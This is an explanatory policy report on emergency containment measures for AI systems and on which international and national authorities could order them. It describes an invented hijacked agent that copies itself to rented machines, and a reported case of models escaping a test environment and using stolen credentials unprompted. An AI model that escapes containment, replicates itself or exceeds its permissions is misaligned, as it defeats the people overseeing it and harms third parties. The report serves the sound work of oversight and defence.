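# Emergency cybersecurity measures for an international AI oversight body: restricting access, containing systems and segmenting networks

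## What the safeguards are and where proposals for an international body stand

Emergency cybersecurity measures for AI are steps that an authority can order at once when an AI system takes part in an attack or acts outside the limits set by its operator, the company or institution that runs it. The measures limit who may use the system and what it may produce, cut the network connections around it, or shut it down. During 2026, scientists, heads of government and AI company executives put forward plans for an international *oversight body* to supervise advanced AI. No international body can order any of these measures today.

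In an invented case, a payroll company in Dublin rents an AI model from an operator in California and uses it as an *agent*, a program that carries out whole tasks on its own. A hospital group in Nairobi notices someone trying thousands of stolen passwords on its servers and traces the traffic to the payroll company's agent, which an intruder has hijacked. The operator suspends the payroll company's account (an *access restriction*) and holds back whatever the agent has produced but not yet sent (an *output restriction*). In Dublin, engineers close the links between the agent's machines and the rest of the company's network. This is an example of *network segmentation*, which means dividing a network into parts with controlled crossings so that trouble in one part stays there. The engineers also block *egress*, the traffic that leaves a segment. But the agent has already started a second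 agent on rented machines in Singapore, using a model that anyone can download. Suspending the account does not affect this second agent, so staff at the Singapore data centre have to find it and stop it.

All of this is *containment*, stopping an incident from spreading by limiting what a system can reach, run or do. If nobody had been able to stop the agents, it would have been a case of *loss of control*. Three companies in three countries acted at a hospital's request, and any of them could have refused or ignored it. An *emergency order*, a binding instruction to apply a protective measure at once, before the normal procedure is complete, would have legally required them to act. The operator could also have switched the model off for every customer in the world. That would have stopped the first agent just as well, but everyone else using the model that night would have lost access.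 Lawyers therefore look for the *least restrictive measure*, the mildest one that would still remove the threat.

### How a model reaches its users, and where a measure can act

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the file. Others keep it in their own or rented data centres, load it into the memory of specialised chips, and let customers use it only through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another in an agreed form. A gateway first checks the customer's key and quota, and a filter may screen the request. The chips then compute an answer piece by piece, and another filter may check the answer before it reaches the customer.

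A chatbot stops once the model has answered, but an agent continues in a loop. A surrounding program reads the model's answer, uses a tool to execute any command in it (such as opening a page or running a script), and sends the result back to the model as the next request. One task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The commands often run on the customer's machine, so an operator who cuts off the model may be unable to stop a script that the agent launched a minute earlier.

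| Point on the path | What an order could require there | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and programming interface | Suspend a customer, lower a quota, switch off tools | Other accounts, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Filter on the answers | Block, delay or review what the model produces | Scripts that are already running |
| Network around the model or the agent's machines | Close crossings, block egress, or impose an *air gap*, with no outside connection at all | Anything that crossed earlier, and links that nobody had recorded |
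| Chips in the data centre | Stop the job or cut the power | Copies in other data centres |
| Stored weights | Lock the file or withdraw the download | Every copy that somebody has already made |

An operator can prepare most of these measures in advance and set one to trigger automatically at a threshold, such as when an agent contacts more than a certain number of unfamiliar addresses in a minute. Like an electrical circuit breaker, this kind of *circuit breaker* is meant to reset quickly.

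The measures in the table protect systems from attack. Operators separately check *integrity*, which means that nobody has altered the models, data or logs. They use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file and that changes completely if a single number in the file changes. Anyone with the fingerprint of the approved weights can recalculate it from the copy in use and compare the two. In logs, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a person who edits one entry must recalculate the fingerprints in every later entry to hide the change. Anyone else who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the edit can still detect it, because the fingerprints no longer match.

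The two aims can conflict. Cutting the power to a server is a quick way to stop an agent, but it also erases the working memory, which may hold traces of what the agent did. Isolation also does not repair a compromised system. If an intruder has already changed a model's weights, putting the model behind an air gap does not restore them.

### What power each proposal would give

Among the political texts, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has the support of the most governments. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries plus the European Commission. *World leaders call for global oversight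 of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 22 leaders, including the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so it probably describes the same list.

The leaders want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, with outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider a new institution that would set standards, verify compliance and call a meeting of states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. In the Dublin case, such a meeting would have come days late, and the states attending would still have had to find someone with the authority to act. As the Hindustan Times pointed out, the declaration is not binding, and governments still have to negotiate the thresholds.

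A *technology stability board* under the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had in mind something like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. A body like that could warn that a model is dangerous and leave the decision to its members.

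About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October calling for an international body to write containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they also want developers to air-gap frontier models from external networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt "high-assurance containment standards" immediately, without waiting for governments to agree on a formal regime. An air gap during development and testing makes an emergency less likely, but it does not establish who may give orders once a model has been released to customers.

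The heads of the companies asked for somewhat stronger powers. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* reported that independent technical experts would run it, the leading AI firms would pay for it, and companies would submit their models for up to 30 days of review. Hassabis added that the approach "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands", even to the point of coordinating a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

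Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also published plans within the same five weeks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three men want a single American-led body that can certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. Amodei's plan goes furthest, as it would let a US federal agency block a release outright, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

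Two proposals from researchers include a power to halt work on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a *conditional AI safety treaty*. Developers who use more than a set amount of computing would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and ban research towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). These prohibitions are MIRI's main instrument and would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong. Because the parties would not trust each other, a technical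 body of the coalition would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

The firmest of these powers apply to training and release, whereas an emergency order mostly concerns a model that people are already using. Neither a 30-day review nor a cap on training would have stopped the agent in Singapore, because its weights were already on the internet. Restricting access, as the three executives propose, comes nearest to an emergency power, provided that the body could do so within hours for a model in service. At a conference beside the UN General Assembly in September, scientists, lawmakers and civil society organisations explicitly called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, El Cronista reported. A design for such a mechanism would also have to specify who can order a shutdown and when.

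### The dispute over a new body

The most significant opposition comes from the United States government, whose country's companies build most of the models in question. Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI in his speech to the General Assembly, days after vowing not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). His administration prefers direct talks with China and a voluntary accord, which six American companies signed at the White House in September.

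Supporters of a body answer that the risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for joining the September declaration and said that effective safeguards will therefore require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that no state or company can manage the risks alone. The 400 scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient, and their argument is stronger, at least for emergencies, because a company that has promised to cooperate can break the promise when cooperating would hurt its interests.

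Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. She said this four days before the scientists published their letter, so she was not responding to it. Her view gets some support from an argument that Nick Moës, head of the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, made at the September conference. He argued that pioneering laws in California and the EU push multinational companies to adapt their models everywhere, because training a separate version for each jurisdiction costs too much.

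That mechanism addresses how companies build models. It does much less about an incident involving a particular agent in a country outside the Union. Von der Leyen, who leads the Commission in which Virkkunen serves, also signed the declaration asking UN members to consider a new institution. The two positions are compatible if the Act is sufficient within Europe but regulating Europe alone is not.

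Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He thinks the recent security incidents resulted mainly from engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agree, since they also complain about badly sealed test environments, and a containment standard is a sensible remedy for bad engineering.

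The disagreement is about how much risk remains once flaws in containment are repaired. Moës and Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI, attribute the lack of a major catastrophe so far to chance or to the models' narrow aims, and they say that models have already shown capabilities for deception, unauthorised plans and self-replication. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The environment had a flaw, which fits LeCun's view, but the models exploited it and then used stolen credentials without any engineer asking them to, which fits the view of Moës and Gleave. If LeCun is right, an oversight body needs little more than a good standard and inspectors to enforce it, but emergency powers become much more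 important if well-built containment can also fail.

National decisions already have worldwide effects. A US export-control decision in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Every user lost access, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in answer to questions from parliament. Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. Giving other countries a voice in such orders might therefore be as important a role for an international body as issuing more of them.

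### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the proposals has yet produced a body with the power to issue emergency orders. The September declaration is open for further signatures, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing when the leaders launched it. The G7 board had not been announced or launched by 22 September. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, became chair of Google DeepMind and said he would devote more time to policy. On 4 December he backed a set of principles that King Charles III presented to AI companies at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) noted that the principles are not intended to shape a future regulatory system.

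Diplomatic attention has moved to Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants the G20 to agree a *Manchester Compact* on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The first is the closest the plan comes to emergency measures, but it doesn't specify who would step in or on whose authority. Burnham's government is prioritising the international agreement over a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

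The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. It would be a natural starting point for an international inspectorate, though currently a weak one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. It also depends on the goodwill of the US government. Until 11 October, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models.

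Citing Politico, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reported that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. He has set himself a deadline of the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

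*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. The institute's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published earlier, in March 2026, was more pessimistic, suggesting that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

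## Who has the legal power to order them

If an international body voted to stop the agent in Singapore, the agent would keep running unless someone turned the vote into an order that bound the company operating the data centre. The technicians there answer to their employer, which answers to Singapore's courts, and neither has to obey the international body. Normally a state gives the decision force in its own law, a national authority directs the operator, and an engineer shuts the agent down. An order can fail at any of these steps, and existing international organisations differ mainly in how much of this process they leave to governments.

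### From the decision to the machine

The decision to order emergency measures may never come, because governments sit on most of the bodies that would make it. A government whose own company or intelligence agency runs the system has a reason to vote no, or to keep asking for more evidence until an order would come too late.

In Britain and many other countries, a treaty organisation's decision does not bind private companies until domestic law makes it binding. British ministers can turn Security Council measures into law under the United Nations Act 1946 without a new Act of Parliament. The US president has a similar power under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which expressly extends to telegraphic, radio and other communications. Both statutes cover only Security Council measures. A new AI body would need its own statute in every country where operators keep machines, because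 a runaway agent could avoid the body's orders by running in a single country without one.

Section 23 of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 lets a minister direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat, but only if the threat is to Singapore's essential services, security, economy, foreign relations or public safety. A threat to a hospital in Nairobi would not qualify unless the minister argued that ignoring it would damage relations with Kenya. The European, Australian and British powers described below have much the same limit. An order could therefore fail even if every institution involved was working properly. A treaty could close this gap by obliging each member to treat any threat certified by the oversight body as if it were a threat to that member.

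A company may hesitate to follow a lawful order because cutting off a customer can break a contract. Australian law shields a company that complies in good faith from claims for damages. An international scheme would probably need the same protection, or operators would wait for their lawyers to review each order before complying.

Governments can also skip the international step, as Washington did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

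### A body that recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows how fast an international body can move when it only gives advice. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The Director-General then decides whether it is one. He must consult the state and hear a committee of outside experts, but does not need their consent. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although his committee had not reached a consensus.

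A declaration lets him issue *temporary recommendations* to states, for example on screening travellers. In choosing them, he must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. The recommendations lapse after three months unless he renews them. The treaty defines them as non-binding advice, so a state that ignores them faces no penalty.

States have ignored the WHO's recommendations. On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared the new coronavirus an emergency and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, a state that goes further than the WHO advises and significantly disrupts international traffic must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can then do little except ask the state to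 reconsider.

In 2020 governments did more than the WHO had recommended because they wanted to protect their own people. In an AI incident, a government would often be tempted to do less than the body advised, to spare a company that it regards as a national asset. Advice works best on an operator that already wants to act and would like an official reason to give its customers. The G7's proposed stability board would probably be an advisory body of this kind.

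### A body whose decisions states must carry out

The UN Security Council has the strongest formal power. Under Article 41 of the United Nations Charter, it can call on members to interrupt communications with a country, completely or partially. The 1945 text lists postal, telegraphic and radio links and "other means of communication", which is broad enough to cover internet cables and cloud services. A partial interruption could presumably be limited to a single network or data centre. Members have agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state that refuses breaks the Charter.

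Before it can use this power, the Council has to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. An attack on one hospital group would hardly qualify as a threat to the peace. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, could each veto a measure against their own companies. The Council acts quickly when its permanent members agree. It demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on the day of the invasion in August 1990 and imposed a trade embargo four days later. But in four days, an AI agent that copies itself to rented machines could spread to a dozen countries.

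Article 40 is closer to an emergency order. In the text that Global Policy Forum reproduces, the Council may call on the parties to comply with *provisional measures* that keep a situation from getting worse, "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties". An AI body could borrow that wording, which would let a government stop an agent immediately without admitting that anyone on its territory had done wrong.

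Lawyers have argued about whether a "call" under Article 40 is legally binding. In 1947 the Council called for an end to the fighting in Indonesia. The United States held that the resolution was adopted under Article 40 and was therefore binding, while other members denied that it was adopted under that article. Neither side claimed that the Council lacked the power to make binding decisions under Article 40, and states raised no legal objection to later binding decisions based on it.

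If a state still refuses, the Council can move from Article 40 to the sanctions in Article 41, and if those prove inadequate, to military action under Article 42. The Council seems very unlikely to agree to a blockade over a data centre, so in practice a refusal would probably lead to sanctions or no further action.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds technical evidence to this political process. Its inspectors report a breach of nuclear safeguards to the Director General, who passes the report to a board of 35 states. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, the board calls on the state to remedy the breach at once and reports it to the Security Council. The agency's own sanctions are limited to withdrawing its technical assistance, asking for materials back and suspending a member's privileges, and it cannot close a reactor.

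Iran's case took years to pass through these stages. An opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. It reported the matter to the Council in February 2006. That July the Council demanded a halt to enrichment under Article 40, and in December it imposed sanctions under Article 41, but Iran went on enriching. This route is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it might suit a case where a state keeps refusing orders and has to be confronted with evidence that other governments trust.

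### Powers that states kept for themselves

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency through which states coordinate telephone, radio and satellite communication. Its constitution contains the articles that most closely fit a network emergency, but none of them empowers the ITU itself to cut off any communications.

Under Article 35, each member may decide on its own to suspend its international telecommunication service. It can suspend all service or only certain routes or kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or passing through. It must immediately notify the other members through the Secretary-General, who has no right to approve or reject the suspension. Article 34 lets a state cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency, provided that it follows its own law.

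How quickly these rights take effect depends on the state using them. Singapore could block the second agent's traffic within minutes and inform Kenya afterwards. Kenya could block everything arriving from the Singapore data centre, but it could not use the treaty to make Singapore act. There is no international order for a state to refuse. A telecom company that disobeyed its own government would face that country's law, because Article 6 of the ITU constitution requires states to impose the rules on the companies they authorise.

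Several other articles would matter to anyone drafting a similar treaty for AI. Members accept no responsibility towards users for damages, so the treaty gives no claim to a business that loses its connection. Messages about the safety of life and exceptionally urgent WHO messages about epidemics have absolute priority. Under Article 48, states keep their entire freedom over military radio. A comparable exemption in an AI treaty would leave out systems that defence ministries run, and some of those systems may be among the most capable at attacking networks.

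### A body that directs companies itself

At least one global organisation, the International Seabed Authority, can give emergency orders to companies. It regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national jurisdiction. Under Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its council can order a contractor to suspend or change its operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. It has this power because companies from member states may mine there only under a contract with the Authority, and the contract obliges them to obey such orders.

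AI operators need no international licence of this kind, so the members of a new body would have to create one. Even then, a determined state could bypass it. The United States, for example, never joined the convention, and in 2025 it opened its own route for companies that want to mine the international seabed.

The European Union is a regional organisation whose members gave it powers by treaty, and it can address AI companies directly rather than through national governments. Under the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according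 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's power to "request" measures as a power to *require* them, which is closer to its effect. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Commission can only fine a provider that refuses; it has no staff who could enter a data centre and lock the weights.

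The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk to the Union. The text attaches no such condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall, although these are the heavier measures. A court would probably still expect evidence of comparable weight, since EU institutions must act proportionately. Lawfare reads the article similarly and calls these three measures the most extreme case.

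The Commission's powers are weakest on speed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3) and close the matter. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the Union's general product rules, including at least ten working days to be heard. The Commission can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, so an order within a day is legally conceivable, but the procedure is closer to a product recall than to a response to an intrusion.

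In the Dublin case, the Commission could direct the Californian company that provides the payroll firm's model, because the company sells it in Europe. The request would cover only the European market, so the company could keep serving customers in Kenya. The agent in Singapore would keep running on a model whose weights nobody can take back.

### National powers that reach the machines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can act within hours, mainly because its emergency directives go to other parts of the government. By law, it may issue one when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. Civilian federal agencies must comply, but the directives do not apply to defence and intelligence systems or to private companies.

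On 19 January 2024, CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-01 about two products from the software company Ivanti, Connect Secure and Policy Secure. Staff used Connect Secure to reach office networks remotely, and attackers were exploiting flaws in it to enter those networks. CISA first told agencies to apply the manufacturer's temporary fix, but attackers found ways around it, so on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every copy of both products by 11:59 pm on 2 February. Before reconnecting a device, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, install corrected software and replace the certificates, keys and passwords stored on it. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had compromised the accounts linked to the devices. CISA later confirmed that attackers had used Ivanti flaws against two of its own systems.

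The order specified which product to cut off, by when, and the conditions for using it again. It carried no fine because one part of the government was instructing the others. CISA could use the same power to make federal agencies stop using a hijacked AI agent immediately, but not to make the company that runs the agent switch it off.

Australia went much further with the *government assistance* powers in its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which apply to private companies. The Act covers some commercial data centres, mainly those that serve governments or other critical infrastructure. The Minister for Home Affairs can authorise action if an incident has affected, is affecting or will imminently affect a critical asset, and if there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied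 that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

The mildest power requires a company to hand over information. An *action direction* requires the company to do something or stop doing it. The minister can authorise one only after concluding that the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident itself, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying the direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

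As a last resort, the government can do the work itself through an *intervention request*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, may then access or alter the company's computers, install software, or disconnect a machine from its network. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree. The minister who authorises the request normally has to consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

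In Australia, an operator therefore cannot block an order by refusing it, at least while the machines are in the country. The other powers described so far rely on the operator's engineers to comply. But to carry out an order itself, an agency needs specialists who can work in an unfamiliar data centre under time pressure, and few countries have many of them.

### Britain's attempt at a switch

In 2026, British politicians tried to add a power to shut down AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill brings data centres under cyber regulation for the first time, generally from a computing load of one megawatt, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It also lets the Technology Secretary issue directions in response to credible cyber threats to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters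 UK Parliament* (2025) gives segmenting high-risk networks as an example of what a minister could order. Ministers intend to lay copies of their directions before Parliament by default, with an exception for national security, according to a letter quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an explicit shutdown power in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system within one. Eleven MPs from several parties supported him, and the campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, as it describes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

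To trigger the power, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a regulated network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise (whether or not it acted autonomously), and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

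Sobel's text was unusually thorough about preparation. Data centres that train or run AI would have had to install shutdown equipment, provide secure channels for receiving a shutdown direction, and hold regular emergency exercises. Neglecting these duties would have been an offence. Regulations could have allowed officials to close the premises and switch off the systems themselves if the minister believed that someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit that offence. The officials would have given the operator written notice and reasons afterwards, and the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. Parliament would have received a report within seven days of any shutdown direction.

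The definitions covered only AI systems that a data centre had made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, argued in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the amendment would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. That is doubtful on the text as drafted, because a model still in the laboratory is not available to the public, and the minister would have had to wait until it had contributed to an actual compromise. An unreleased model that escaped from a test environment might have fallen outside the power altogether.

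The government never endorsed the amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated the Bill's remaining stages on 16 June. The Bill still lacked the power when it reached the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own version on 7 September. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he calls it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

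Ministers rejected this too, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument is good for a model on foreign servers but much weaker for an attack running from a data centre in Britain, because a shutdown would at least end that attack. If every government reasoned this way, an international body would have nobody to pass its orders to.

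A technology executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot raised a more practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. He argued that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. He would prefer that operators know exactly what each agent can access and can revoke one system's access without affecting the rest. He is right that operators should prepare this way, but his objection applies more to the nickname "kill switch" than to Sobel's clause, which did allow a minister to shut down a single AI system.

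In October the government proposed a power of its own, to carry out inspections. An amendment tabled on 19 October is meant to help officials establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, with details to follow in secondary legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered if, for instance, a British energy company used its model. The same package would limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. If that restriction stays as described, a global oversight body might struggle to get any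 British incident data.

Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote due eight days later. Sobel's requirements for equipment, secure channels and exercises are still worth copying, because an operator that has never rehearsed a shutdown will be slow to carry one out, whoever orders it.

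### The powers compared

| Authority | Addressee | Measure | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, Articles 40 and 41 | States | Provisional measures; interruption of communications | Days if the permanent members agree | Binding on states; sanctions or force after refusal |
| WHO Director-General | States | Temporary recommendations | Days | Advice, with no penalty |
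| IAEA board | The state in breach, then the Security Council | Call to remedy the breach; report to the Council | Months or years | Loss of assistance and privileges; anything stronger needs the Council |
| Any ITU member state | Telecom companies under its law | Suspend services or cut off private traffic | Immediate, with notice to other states | A right of the state; national law binds the company |
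| International Seabed Authority | Mining contractors | Suspend or change operations | Depends on a vote of its council | Binding through the convention and the mining contract |
| European Commission, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Normally weeks; faster if urgent | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
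| CISA | US civilian federal agencies | Fix, disconnect or rebuild systems | About two days in the Ivanti case | Binding on agencies, without fines |
| Australian Minister for Home Affairs | Companies responsible for critical infrastructure | Direct the company, or have a state agency intervene | No fixed waiting period; normally consultation first | Up to two years in prison for disobeying an action direction |
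| UK Technology Secretary, under the Bill | Regulators and regulated firms, including data centres | Monitor, segment or otherwise protect networks | No AI case yet | Binding once the Bill is in force |
| UK Secretary of State, under Sobel's amendment (not adopted) | Data centres | Shut down a site or an AI system | Immediate, with a report to Parliament within seven days | None, because the government did not accept it |

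## Deciding whether an incident justifies an order

Whoever holds an emergency power has to decide whether the facts justify using it, usually before most of them are known. In the Dublin case, an official would first see only the hospital group's complaint from Nairobi. She could not tell from it whether an AI system was behind the attack, who ran that system, or whether the company could stop it. She would need a report from someone who knew more, and would then have to check it, judge how serious the incident was and find a measure that fit, all while the agent kept working.

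### Reports and their deadlines

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the serious-incident reporting rules in the EU's Code of Practice. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code voluntarily as one way to comply with the AI Act. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and cases where an intruder or the model itself copies the weights out of secure storage. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

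The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the attack began. The company has to report even a suspected link if it thinks the link is reasonably likely. Its first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, what the company has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company can send its analysis of the causes later. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

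So the Californian operator could report the Nairobi attack on the fifth day and still meet the deadline. That would be soon enough for an investigation, but by then the second agent would have been running in Singapore for most of a week.

American deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to report it to law enforcement if the threat is imminent. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In November 2026, California's state government proposed cutting its 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء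 الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

An incident report achieves little unless the recipient is ready to act on it. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, therefore proposes a rapid response in two parts. First, the company notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a phone line or mailbox monitored around the clock. The company briefly describes what happened, the effects and its response so far. Second, if the incident needs containing, the agency coordinates the companies and other authorities that must contain it.

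Ortega took this pattern from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report the escape of a genetically engineered organism within 24 hours. Containment times varied much more in Ortega's examples. The US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, while the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island about 56 hours after the meltdown. Air traffic controllers were already in radio contact with the airliners and used to directing them, whereas an AI oversight body would start with no such connection to data centres.

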